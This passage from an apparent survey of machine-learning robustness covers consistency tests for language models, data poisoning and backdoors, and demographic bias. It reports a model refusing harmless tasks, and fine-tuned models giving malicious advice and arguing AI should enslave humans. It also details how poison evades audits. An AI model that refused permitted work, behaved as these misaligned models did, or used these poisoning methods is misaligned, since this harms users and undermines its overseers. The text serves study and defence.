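Words can't be changed by tiny numerical amounts, so testers of language models have to decide which changes shouldn't matter. They might reword a question, reorder the answer options, alter the layout or add a typing error. According to *Hallucination-R1* (2026), recent studies have found that rewording a question without changing its meaning can substantially lower a model's accuracy or make its answers inconsistent. It also criticises testers for usually aiming for varied wording with the same meaning and not looking for the versions most likely to cause a factual error. Without that search, the tests are closer to random noise than to an attack.

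*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency on 544 short tasks, in 136 families of an original and three variants. To make the variants, the researchers changed the names, reordered the clauses or altered the layout of a picture. A variant may have a different right answer, but it should require the same skill and be equally difficult. One task is to look at a picture and count the coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

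The researchers ran each task six times on each of 18 models. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers then estimated the chance that a model would be right all 16 times if it tried each of the four tasks in a family four times. For the five best models, this chance averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

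This measure is very strict. If a model answers a task correctly c times out of six, the chance that four of those tries, drawn at random, are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. With five correct answers out of six this is 5/15, or one third, although the model was right 83% of the time. The researchers multiply the results for the four tasks to get the score for the family.

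Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the score came from tasks that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from tasks on which its results varied. The input was identical each time, so varying results do not show input sensitivity. A model that always fails one variant and always solves the other three is a much clearer case, and many failures were of this kind. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one task. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models failed that variant on 78 of 108 tries, and failed the other three tasks a combined 11 times.

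These figures also show how much an adversary gains by choosing the wording. GPT-6.2 Astra's average error was 2.2%, but someone who could try each of the four versions four times would find a mistake in 7.6% of the families. If the 16 tries had been independent, the figure would have been about 30%. It is lower because Astra's mistakes are concentrated in a few tasks that it nearly always gets wrong, and repeating the other tasks gains the adversary little.

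Another language model classified about 73% of the wrong answers as misperceptions of a picture. Longer reasoning helped much less with visual tasks than with others. For Gemini 4 Carbon, it raised the chance of 16 correct answers from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved a familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of noticing what was different. These errors are the reverse of input sensitivity, because a small change should have altered the answer but did not.

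Safeguards against misuse caused some of the failures. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of its tries, although all the tasks were harmless. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures, which lowered the model's chance of 16 correct answers from 67.4% to 63.0%.

The test doesn't show how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that had made at least one of several models fail. The researchers weren't attacking the models, but they did search for inputs that would defeat them, as people do to find the natural adversarial examples in the 2019 taxonomy. This selection is less of a problem for comparing current models, since 16 of the 18 came out after the researchers had finished collecting the tasks. People also failed some of the tasks. Individual volunteers, working without tools, got 90.8% of the original tasks right on one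 try, a lower share than the best models got. The researchers didn't test the volunteers over 16 tries.

### Ordinary and hostile prompts

The results for image classifiers are a reason not to assume that, in general, a model that answers consistently however users word their questions is also hard to jailbreak. There is some support for a link in one special case. The change that Zverev and colleagues made to separate instructions from data improved both ordinary behaviour and resistance to prompt injection.

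*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) examined how a model's resistance to jailbreaks depends on its persona, a description in the prompt of the character it should adopt. The success rate of attacks varied with the personality trait described, and was highest for openness and lowest for agreeableness. Rewording the descriptions without changing the trait had less effect. The success rates stayed fairly similar, and the order of the traits remained the same.

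These success rates don't show whether the models that resisted attacks best were also the most consistent on ordinary questions. To find out, researchers would need to run both tests on the same varied set of models, as *Beyond Accuracy* did for images. But the persona results show how a harmless choice can affect security. A company that writes a persona only to set its chatbot's tone could unknowingly make it easier to attack.

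## Incomplete, wrong and poisoned training data

Training data can make a model fail even if no one tampers with the model's inputs. Gaps and mistakes in the training examples tend to carry over into the model, whether they come from carelessness or sabotage.

### Five defects

Missing coverage means that the training data contain too few examples of a situation in which the model will be used. The pedestrian detector, for example, had no night scenes in its data. Training never penalised its errors at night, so its behaviour after dark is a by-product of training on daytime pictures. When the missing examples are of a particular group of people, they can cause demographic bias.

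Wrong labels shift a classifier's parameters towards wrong answers. If an annotator marks one stop sign as a speed limit sign, the mistake usually does little harm, because a hundred similar pictures with the right label outweigh it. But if the annotators mislabel every stop sign with snow on it, there are no correct examples of snowy stop signs to offset the errors, and the classifier learns to misclassify them.

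Outdated data were correct when they were collected. A model trained on five-year-old rental contracts may accurately reproduce the rents of that time, but its estimates fall further behind with every rent increase. Checking the data against the original contracts would reveal no errors.

A spurious cue is a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with it, such as the water behind most waterbirds in Sagawa and colleagues' pictures. A model that relies on the cue fails when the cue is missing, as in a picture of a duck in a field.

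Duplicates in training data give one example the weight of several. They do more damage when copies of training examples end up in the test set, because the model may have memorised the answers. If a fifth of the test pictures are copies that the model gets right, and it gets 80% of the new pictures right, its score is 84%, which understates how often it will make errors on users' pictures.

### The same defects on purpose

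An attacker can produce any of the five defects by deleting pictures, changing labels, restoring old records, planting cues or submitting the same false claim many times. Planted cues are the most useful to an attacker. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned examples pair a spurious cue that the attacker controls, called a trigger, with the answer the attacker wants, so the model learns to give that answer whenever the trigger appears.

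Siva Kumar and colleagues distinguish indiscriminate poisoning, which makes a system generally useless, from targeted poisoning, which makes it misclassify specific examples. Indiscriminate poisoning raises average error, so a test on clean data should reveal it. Targeted poisoning can leave the average almost unchanged, because the inputs the model gets wrong are rare or absent from the test set. Accidental flaws in the training data can have the same effect by chance, but an attacker can choose where the model fails, check that its ordinary scores still look normal, and decide when to trigger the failure.

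Poisoned data can look ordinary. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied FLIP, a published attack that changes labels but not pictures. The attack changed 1,500 labels, or 3%, in CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 training pictures in ten classes. In the version meant to turn dogs into cats, 1,416 of the 1,500 changed labels belonged to pictures of dogs, and all but one of the 1,500 became "cat". Random mistakes would have put about 150 in each class.

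In another version, the attacker wanted trucks to pass for deer. The classifier trained on the poisoned labels classified 99.7% of trucks as deer when the pictures carried the trigger, a faint wave pattern. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures was 89.5%, compared with 92.6% for a classifier trained on correct labels. The attack lowered accuracy somewhat, but a developer who has only the poisoned labels has no clean model to compare with.

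### Scattered errors and aimed errors

Learning theory gives a measure of how much the attacker's choice of location adds. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, considered labels that flip at random. Let η be the probability that a label is wrong, and suppose that a candidate rule gives the wrong answer on a share d of all inputs. The rule disagrees with a label either when the rule is wrong and the label right, or when the rule is right and the label wrong. Its total rate of disagreement is

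d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

The correct rule, for which d is 0, disagrees with a share η of the labels. As long as η is below one half, every worse rule disagrees more often. A learner can therefore pick the rule with the fewest disagreements, provided it has enough examples to see the difference. If there are N candidate rules, and η is now an upper limit on the noise, the learner gets an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ from

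m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

examples. With a million rules, a target error of 5% and a confidence of 99%, it needs about 24,000 examples if a tenth of the labels are wrong. If 40% are wrong, it needs about 382,000. More data can thus make up for a great deal of random noise.

The theorem assumes that the list of rules is finite and contains the correct one, that each label flips independently with the same probability, and that the inputs are intact. It also does not account for the time needed to search the list. Angluin and Laird showed that this search is intractable in general, although they found a fast method for one important class of rules.

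Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, a paper from 1993, replaced chance with an adversary. With probability β, each example the learner receives is one that the adversary has made up, input and label included. The adversary knows the correct rule, how often each input occurs and what the learner has worked out so far. Kearns and Li proved that no learning algorithm, however much data and time it has, can guarantee an error below ε once β reaches

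ε / (1 + ε)

For a target of 5% this is about 4.8%.

A simplified version of the proof needs only two candidate rules. Suppose that a share ε = 5% of road signs have snow on them and that the rules agree about every sign except these. The adversary controls a share β of the data and uses all of it for snowy signs with the wrong label. Correctly labeled snowy signs make up a share (1 − β)ε of the data. The two shares are equal when β = ε/(1 + ε), and each label is then equally common on snowy signs. The data would look the same if the other rule were correct, so the learner can only guess, and a wrong guess gives an error of 5%.

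This theorem also assumes that the learner must succeed on every distribution of inputs, including the one with the snow, and that the class contains two rules that overlap so that some inputs belong to both, some to neither, and some to each rule alone. Kearns and Li show that all the classes they study meet this second condition. The limit can rise if the model may answer partly at random. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* gives a strategy that, for one family of rules, tolerates almost 2ε/(1 + 2ε), or about 9.1% for the same target.

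If 4.8% of the labels flipped at random instead, only about one snowy sign in 21 would have the wrong label, and the other twenty would outvote it. The adversary does much more damage with the same number of errors because they all fall in one place. Honest annotators who mislabel every snowy sign break Angluin and Laird's assumption that errors are independent in the same way. Kearns and Li justified their model with similar examples, such as an "occasionally faulty teacher" and transmission equipment that malfunctions in bursts. So the two theorems separate scattered errors from concentrated ones, whether or not anyone intended them. Malice still matters because an adversary will find the most damaging concentration, which an accident would produce only by chance.

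### A dosing model

Siva Kumar and colleagues illustrate poisoning with a medical study. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) used the records of 5,700 patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner. They predicted the right dose with linear regression, which adds up weighted facts about a patient, such as age and certain genes. They then added false records, chosen by an optimisation method to maximise the model's error. When 8% of the training data were false, the predicted dose changed by about 75% for half of the patients. At 20%, under one type of regression, it changed by about 139% for half of the patients.

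No patient received these doses, and the models are simple by today's standards. The attack was also indiscriminate, so a hospital that tested the model on trustworthy records would see that something was wrong. But keeping the training data secret would not have helped the hospital much, because attacks built from a different set of records usually worked about as well.

Jagielski and colleagues found that statistical methods designed for random noise performed poorly against poisoned data. Their defence, TRIM, fits the model, keeps the records it predicts best, refits the model to those and repeats. The resulting error was typically within 1% of the unpoisoned model's. A later study, *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020), used only 2% poisoned data and found that a related defence significantly reduced the number of patients with unacceptable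 doses.

TRIM also comes with a guarantee that, even under the worst possible attack, the ideal version of the method fits most of the honest records nearly as well as an unpoisoned model would. This is consistent with Kearns and Li because the guarantee doesn't cover every honest record. With 1,000 honest records and 200 false ones, it covers about 800 of the honest records, and the other 200 could belong to patients with an unusual condition. A record that the model predicts badly may come from such a patient instead of an attacker. Trimming data to defend against poisoning can therefore delete the few examples of a rare condition and create missing coverage.

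### Why 250 documents can be enough

Researchers long described poisoning of language models by the percentage of training text that an attacker controls. On that view, large models should be safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would need more poisoned text to reach the same percentage. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, through the training text.

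The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The poisoned models produced gibberish after the trigger phrase and wrote normally without it. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

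Such a small share of the data can do this without contradicting either noise theorem, because both theorems concern average error over the inputs that occur in use. If nobody types the trigger phrase by accident, a model can meet any target for average error and still fail every time an attacker uses the phrase.

Untargeted corruption follows a different pattern. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share p of the training text at random and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, was roughly

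Δ ≈ C p^a

where C and a depend on the model's size and on how long it has trained. Here the fraction matters, so adding clean text should dilute the harm. For a backdoor the number of poisoned documents matters, and clean text dilutes it much less.

The 250-document result has limits. Souly and colleagues did not test models above 13 billion parameters, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn. They also did not test whether a backdoor survives the realistic further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In their smaller experiments, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

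*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) provides some evidence on whether poisoning survives further training, though for planted opinions rather than backdoors. The study inserted text into public discussions to make models prefer one of two rivals. In the smallest model, with poisoned text making up 0.1% of the data, preference for the favoured rival rose from 55.3% to 73.9%. Further training to follow instructions cut this 18.6-point rise to 7.4 points. In models ten to twenty times larger, less than 15% of the effect remained.

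### Narrow data, broad misbehaviour

Flawed data about one subject can also change how a model behaves on others. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious advice on matters unrelated to code and argued that AI should enslave humans. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, report that the training data were 6,000 programming tasks with insecure answers. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to selected questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% before, and the newer GPT-4.1 did so about half the time.

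Models trained on secure code did not change in this way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the users in the examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The faulty code alone therefore cannot explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns the intent the examples imply, which in the harmful version is to deceive the user.

Betley and colleagues warn that a developer could fine-tune a model on code full of security holes without noticing them, or that an attacker could supply such code. They also trained models with backdoors, which misbehave only when a message contains a trigger. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that something very like a backdoor can arise without anybody planning it. Researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then tried to repair it by training it on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model then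 gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the prompt resembled the original coding data, it still gave substantial numbers of misaligned answers to two of the eight questions.

The effect doesn't appear in every model. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reproduced it in four large models, including two from Alibaba's Qwen series, while *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) cites an earlier test in which a smaller Qwen model didn't show it. Findings also differ on how much flawed data it takes. Betley and colleagues cite a follow-up in which at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure for the effect to appear. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) found substantial dishonesty when only 1% of the data were misaligned. The two results come from different models and measure different behaviour, so neither gives a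 general threshold.

The choice of harmful examples may matter more than their share. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), one selected 5% of a harmful dataset produced misaligned answers up to 60% of the time, while a different 5% did so only 20%. An attacker who can choose the examples can therefore do more harm than random errors would, as in the noise theorems. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found in one model that a fixed amount of bad data had more effect when it covered more topics.

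Training data can cause misalignment even when they contain no mistakes. *Position* (2026) fine-tuned models on two datasets of harmless personal preferences, and 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent answers were misaligned, close to the 4.0% that another team had measured after training on deliberately bad code. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the origin of the internal features involved in this kind of misalignment and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Such stories can appear in training data without anyone planting them, and a check for false statements would not remove them.

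### What data audits catch

Honest labelling mistakes are common enough to hide an attack. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt and colleagues (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets. They used Confident Learning, a method that flags labels a trained model considers unlikely, and had people check the results. They estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average, although correcting them did not change how the models ranked. FLIP needed to change only 3% of labels, so an auditor who counted the wrong labels in a sample could not tell such an attack from ordinary carelessness.

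Dey and Islam tried Confident Learning on the poisoned pictures, deleted the most suspicious ones and trained a new classifier on the rest. The trigger still worked on 51.3% of trucks and 67.3% of dogs. Their preferred audit compares each picture with the average of every class and deletes pictures that fit another class better than their own. With the same number of deletions, it reduced the attack's success rate to 0.2% for trucks and 25.7% for dogs. So a tool that finds accidental mistakes also finds some poisoned pictures, but it may miss enough of them for the attack to work.

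This did not show in the usual detection score. For the dogs, Confident Learning scored 0.959 and the better audit 0.951, where 1 is perfect. The score covers the entire ranking of 50,000 pictures, while an auditor deletes only the few thousand at the top. A similar problem occurs with accidental defects. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) studied recordings in which a robot's gripper let go too early, and the detection score was again a poor predictor of how well the trained robot performed. That experiment covered only one task and one defect, and 80% of its recordings were flawed, compared with perhaps 20% to 40% in real collections. In both cases, a more reliable test is to train the model on the cleaned data and check how it behaves.

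An audit also works badly if it relies on a model trained on the suspect labels. Dey and Islam ran the same test on two sets of descriptions of the pictures. It scored 0.546, barely better than guessing, with descriptions from the poisoned classifier, and 0.967 with descriptions from a public image model that had not been trained on the labels. SPECTRE, a defence that uses the poisoned classifier, stopped the attack on trucks, but only by deleting a fifth of the training pictures, most of them unpoisoned.

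An attacker who knows about an audit can also design the poison to pass it. When Dey and Islam simulated this for the dogs, their preferred audit found only 1.4% of the changed labels, but staying hidden made the attack much weaker. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes a harder case, in which poisoned pictures keep labels that look correct, so simple label checks don't detect them.

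No single audit covers all the defects. The table matches each one with a check that follows from how it causes errors.

| Problem | Suitable check | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Missing coverage | Compare the data with a list of conditions the system must handle | Conditions that nobody listed |
| Wrong labels | Have a second person label a sample; run a label audit | Poison with plausible labels |
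| Outdated data | Record collection dates and test on recent cases | Old information in newly dated records |
| Spurious cues | Test on examples where the cue and the answer come apart | Cues that nobody suspects, including triggers |
| Duplicates | Search for copies within and between training and test data | Heavily edited copies |
| Poisoning | Record who supplied and changed each item; search for triggers | Poison from an approved source |

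Reading a random sample of the data works well for finding common defects but rarely catches a small backdoor. In the largest models that Souly and colleagues trained, about one token (a word or piece of a word) in 620,000 came from a poisoned document. If all documents were equally long, someone who read 10,000 of them would have less than a 2% chance of finding a poisoned one. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests looking inside the model instead. An internal feature linked to a "toxic persona" became more active when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning data were incorrect. Monitoring that feature might reveal a bad dataset whether the cause was an accident or an attack, but 5% is thousands of times the poisoned share in the backdoor experiments.

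Provenance checks, which trace where data came from and who changed them, address poisoning more directly. A digital fingerprint can show that nobody has altered a file since its publisher recorded the fingerprint but, like Alice's authentication code, it does not catch earlier mistakes. FLIP changes only the labels, so records of the pictures alone would not have exposed it, and labels need their own records. Such records may be of little use for text from the public web. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from 2023 that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. A thousand forum comments praising the same product may also read the same whether they come from satisfied customers or from one company with a thousand accounts.

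## Demographic bias

Gaps and wrong labels in training data can make a model fail some groups of people more often than others. This is one kind of demographic bias. "Bias" also has a purely statistical meaning, a deviation from the true value. *A Proposal for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Down and colleagues, 2021), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives both meanings. It connects the social one with two legal terms, differential treatment (direct discrimination) and disparate impact (indirect discrimination).

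### Errors, treatment and outcomes

Testers measure bias in at least three ways. They can compare error rates across groups, for example by using worst-group error. They can check whether the model treats two people alike when they differ only in their group. Or they can compare how often each group gets the job or the loan, whether or not the individual decisions were right.

These measures can give conflicting results. Suppose an employer gives a test to 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. The table shows four situations.

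| Situation | Qualified applicants rejected | Same score, same decision? | Applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate test; 60 people in A and 30 in B are qualified | A 0%, B 0% | Yes | A 60%, B 30% |
| The same, but with 45 places reserved for each group | A 25%, B 0% | No | A 45%, B 45% |
| Test understates B's ability; 50 people in each group are qualified; one pass mark | A 0%, B 40% | Yes | A 50%, B 30% |
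| The same, but with a lower pass mark for B | A 0%, B 0% | No | A 50%, B 50% |

An auditor who only compared applicants with equal scores would approve the single pass mark that rejects 40% of B's qualified applicants, and would object to the lower pass mark, which gets every decision right. Anyone who calls a system biased therefore needs to say which measure they used.

### How bias arises without intent

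Sampling is one cause of demographic bias. Developers often use the data that are easiest to get. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of online questionnaires, which leave out everyone who is not online. A model trained on the answers has little information about those people, although nobody decided to exclude them.

Labels can be biased even when the sample is complete. There is no direct record of who commits crimes, so a developer may use arrests instead. If the police patrol one district twice as heavily as another, they may record more offences there for the same behaviour. A model that predicts arrests perfectly would then overstate the risk posed by people in the heavily patrolled district.

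Proxies are inputs that stand in for something else. Schwartz and colleagues mention hiring tools that use an applicant's distance from the workplace, which can disadvantage people from certain neighbourhoods. Deleting sex or ethnicity from the data does not solve this problem, because a model can infer them from other information, such as browsing history.

The training objective can also favour the majority. If group A supplies 90% of the examples and group B the rest, a change that lowers A's error by one percentage point and raises B's by eight still lowers the average error, so ordinary training will favour it.

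### Two errors in face recognition

A face recognition system turns each photograph into a list of numbers and computes a similarity score s for any two photographs. If the score reaches a threshold T, the system treats them as showing the same person. It can make two kinds of error:

False match rate = P(s ≥ T, given two different people)

False non-match rate = P(s < T, given the same person twice)

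Raising the similarity threshold makes false matches rarer and false non-matches more common. Most systems use one threshold for everyone. If pairs of strangers in one group tend to get higher similarity scores than pairs in another, the first group will have a higher rate of false matches.

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) measured false matches and false non-matches for NIST by running 189 mostly commercial algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. False match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. With good photographs, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common among eastern Europeans. They were also more common among women, children and the elderly.

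These figures are out of date, but NIST's explanation of the two errors still holds. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false non-matches depend strongly on the photograph. For example, poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a camera at the wrong height can photograph a tall person at an angle. False matches occur even with excellent photographs, and NIST suggests that they can occur when the training data has too few examples of a group. A result from 2019 supports this. Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, presumably because their developers had more such faces to train on.

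Leading algorithms have since become much more accurate, but large differences between groups remain. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) reports that one algorithm's false match rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, about 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. Other algorithms are far more even. In one search system, no group had more than three times as many false alarms as eastern European women, but in another, East Asian women had about 200 times as many.

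In the June 2026 talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) showed results for an algorithm that searches a database for a face. When the person was not in the database, the algorithm still returned a match for 1 in 16 East Asian women, compared with about 1 in 1,300 eastern European men. The women's rate is about 80 times as high, partly because NIST's test database contains 94,115 East Asian women and only 17,188 eastern European men. An East Asian woman therefore has about 5.5 times as many chances of matching someone of her own group as an eastern European man has of matching someone of his. Allowing for this leaves a factor of about 15.

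### The same error for impostors and bystanders

The harm a false match causes depends on what the system is for. When a phone or a border gate checks one person's face against one stored photograph, a false match lets an impostor in. A high false match rate for one group is therefore a security weakness, because the system is more likely to accept an impostor from that group as another member of it.

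Suppose a thief has 500 stolen identity cards, all from people of the thief's own sex, age group and region, and tries each one once at an unattended terminal. The chance that at least one try succeeds is

1 − (1 − FMR)^500

where FMR is the false match rate for that group. At 1 in 100,000 the chance is about 0.5%, and at 1 in 1,000 it is about 39%. With a single card the chances are 0.001% and 0.1%. The calculation assumes that the tries are independent and that the thief makes no effort to resemble the cardholders.

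The system's owner may not notice the problem, because an average over all groups hides it. Cardholders in the group with the high false-match rate also get the worst protection, since theirs are the cards an impostor from that group can use. Apple acknowledges a similar difference for Face ID, which unlocks its phones. The company puts the chance of a false match at less than 1 in a million but warns that it is higher for twins, similar-looking siblings and children under 13.

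Suppose a stadium compares its visitors with a watchlist of 500 banned people. If everyone on the list belongs to the visitor's demographic group and the system compares the faces one by one, the same formula gives the chance that an innocent visitor sets off an alarm. Among 10,000 innocent visitors, there would be about 50 false alarms at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 and about 3,900 at 1 in 1,000. These errors harm visitors even though no one is attacking the system.

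In three uses of face recognition that NIST compares, extra false matches for one demographic group harm different people. When a pharmacy uses it to check who may collect a prescription, the false matches mainly harm the pharmacist, who may hand drugs to a fraudster. At an aircraft gate they harm the airline, and with a watchlist they harm bystanders.

An algorithm with equal false match rates can still produce unequal false alarms. Suppose the rate is 1 in a million per comparison for everyone, and a police database holds 200,000 people from one group and 50,000 from another. If false matches occur only within groups, an innocent person from the larger group has an 18% chance of matching somebody, and one from the smaller group has a 5% chance. If the police have arrested one group more often, its innocent members are more likely to match for that reason alone.

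### A known bias in police searches

British police forces use facial recognition to search a national database of about 19 million custody photographs for suspects. At the setting they used, the algorithm returned the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test. When the person was not in the database, the algorithm still returned a match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

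Police chiefs had learned of the bias in September 2024. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council first ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month. The drop does not show how many useful leads the police lost, because some of the missing matches would have been wrong.

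The bias was an unintended result of how the company had built the algorithm. But people who knew about the bias deliberately kept the lower threshold. They wanted more leads, not more false matches among Black women, so their decision resembles the deliberate but non-malicious faults that Avižienis and colleagues describe.

The police also had a technical remedy. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the supplier's algorithms improved greatly between 2018 and 2024 for the group on which they performed worst, West African women aged 65 and over. The Home Office said in December 2025 that it had bought a new algorithm that could run without significant differences between groups. Yet police inspectors still found bias in the system in November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective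 Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage. Some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead that needs further evidence.

As of November 2025, British forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from these searches. In the United States, there were at least nine documented cases by March 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. In one of them, Porcha Woodruff was held for 11 hours over a carjacking while eight months pregnant, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. The true numbers in both countries could be higher, because a wrongful arrest is counted only if someone traces it to the software.

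### Language models that screen job applicants

With language models, testers can easily compare matched cases by changing only the name on a document. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025), David Rozado gave 22 models a job description and two suitable CVs, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better. Each pair appeared twice with the names swapped, so differences between the CVs could not explain any overall preference for one gender.

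All the models favoured the women's names across 70 professions when they had to choose between candidates, but the difference was negligible when they rated one CV at a time. A company that tested only individual ratings would therefore have missed most of the bias.

Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found a similar problem in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). In simple tests, telling the model in the prompt not to discriminate had seemed to remove bias. Karvonen and Marks added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the best 10% of candidates. The models then favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. When the researchers neutralised the parts of the models' internal representations linked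 to race and sex, the difference was always below 2.5%.

This bias runs in the opposite direction to the one AVID recorded for BERT, which reproduced stereotypes against women. A tester who looks only for discrimination against a traditionally disadvantaged group could miss a preference for it. The models in both studies are now old, so the sizes of the gaps may no longer apply. Both studies measured how models treated matched CVs, so they cannot show which group would get more jobs from a real pool of applicants.

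### Adversaries who use bias or create it

An adversary can exploit an unintended bias. An impostor can work with someone from a group with a high false match rate, while people who want to avoid recognition benefit from false non-matches. Grother reports that a 2024 Clearview AI algorithm missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men when it searched with photographs taken ten years after they had entered the database as young teenagers. A fugitive enrolled at that age has a better chance of escaping a search, even without a disguise.

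In Rozado's hiring tests, adding preferred pronouns beside a candidate's name slightly improved the odds of selection, whichever pronouns they were. An applicant who knew this could add pronouns just to gain an advantage.

An adversary can also create bias by poisoning training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020) used an optimisation method to find false records that would widen the gap between groups in a model's decisions. The attack also worked when the attacker did not know the target model's details and had to prepare the records on a substitute model.

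Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2021), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, developed two further methods. One places false records close to real people in the data, so that the model learns the wrong decision for people like them. The other strengthens the statistical link between a protected trait and the model's decision. Both papers used small tables of data, such as credit and criminal-justice records, so they are weak evidence about today's language models. But Souly and colleagues (2025) found that a nearly constant number of documents can plant a backdoor in models of different sizes, which makes similar attacks on larger models more plausible. They did not test whether a name or dialect could serve as the trigger.

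A rival or an activist might want such an attack because a biased model exposes its operator to lawsuits and bad publicity. Someone might also want to harm the group directly.

### Defences that widen the gap

Defending a model against attacks can produce unequal errors. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) used adversarial training on a model that classifies CIFAR-10 pictures. The model resisted attack on 67% of the pictures of cars but only 17% of the pictures of cats. CIFAR-10 has the same number of pictures in each class, so a shortage of cat pictures cannot explain the difference. Xu and colleagues argue that some classes are harder to separate from the others and that adversarial training makes this disadvantage worse.

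Later experiments showed the same pattern. In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, Ma, Wang and Liu (2022) trained models to withstand input changes of different sizes. The difference in robustness between classes grew as the changes used in training got larger.

Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2021) provide a closer comparison to demographic bias than the gap between cats and cars. In *Fairness Through Robustness*, they estimated the smallest change to each input that would alter the model's answer. In collections of face images, this change was smaller for some groups of people than for others, so an adversary would need less effort to cause an error about them. These results are also dated, and because they concern classifiers, they do not show how much a defence would change the false match rates in NIST's tests.

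Security and equal treatment can be compatible. NIST advises operators to set the threshold so that false matches stay rare even for the group that has the most of them. In access control this stops more impostors, and with a watchlist it protects more bystanders. However, the system will also miss more people it should recognise, an effect British forces complained about when the number of leads fell.

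### Injustice or vulnerability?

Some people object that bias belongs in discrimination law and not in a catalogue of vulnerabilities, because unfair treatment does not defeat a system's protections. NVIDIA makes a similar argument against CVEs for biased models.

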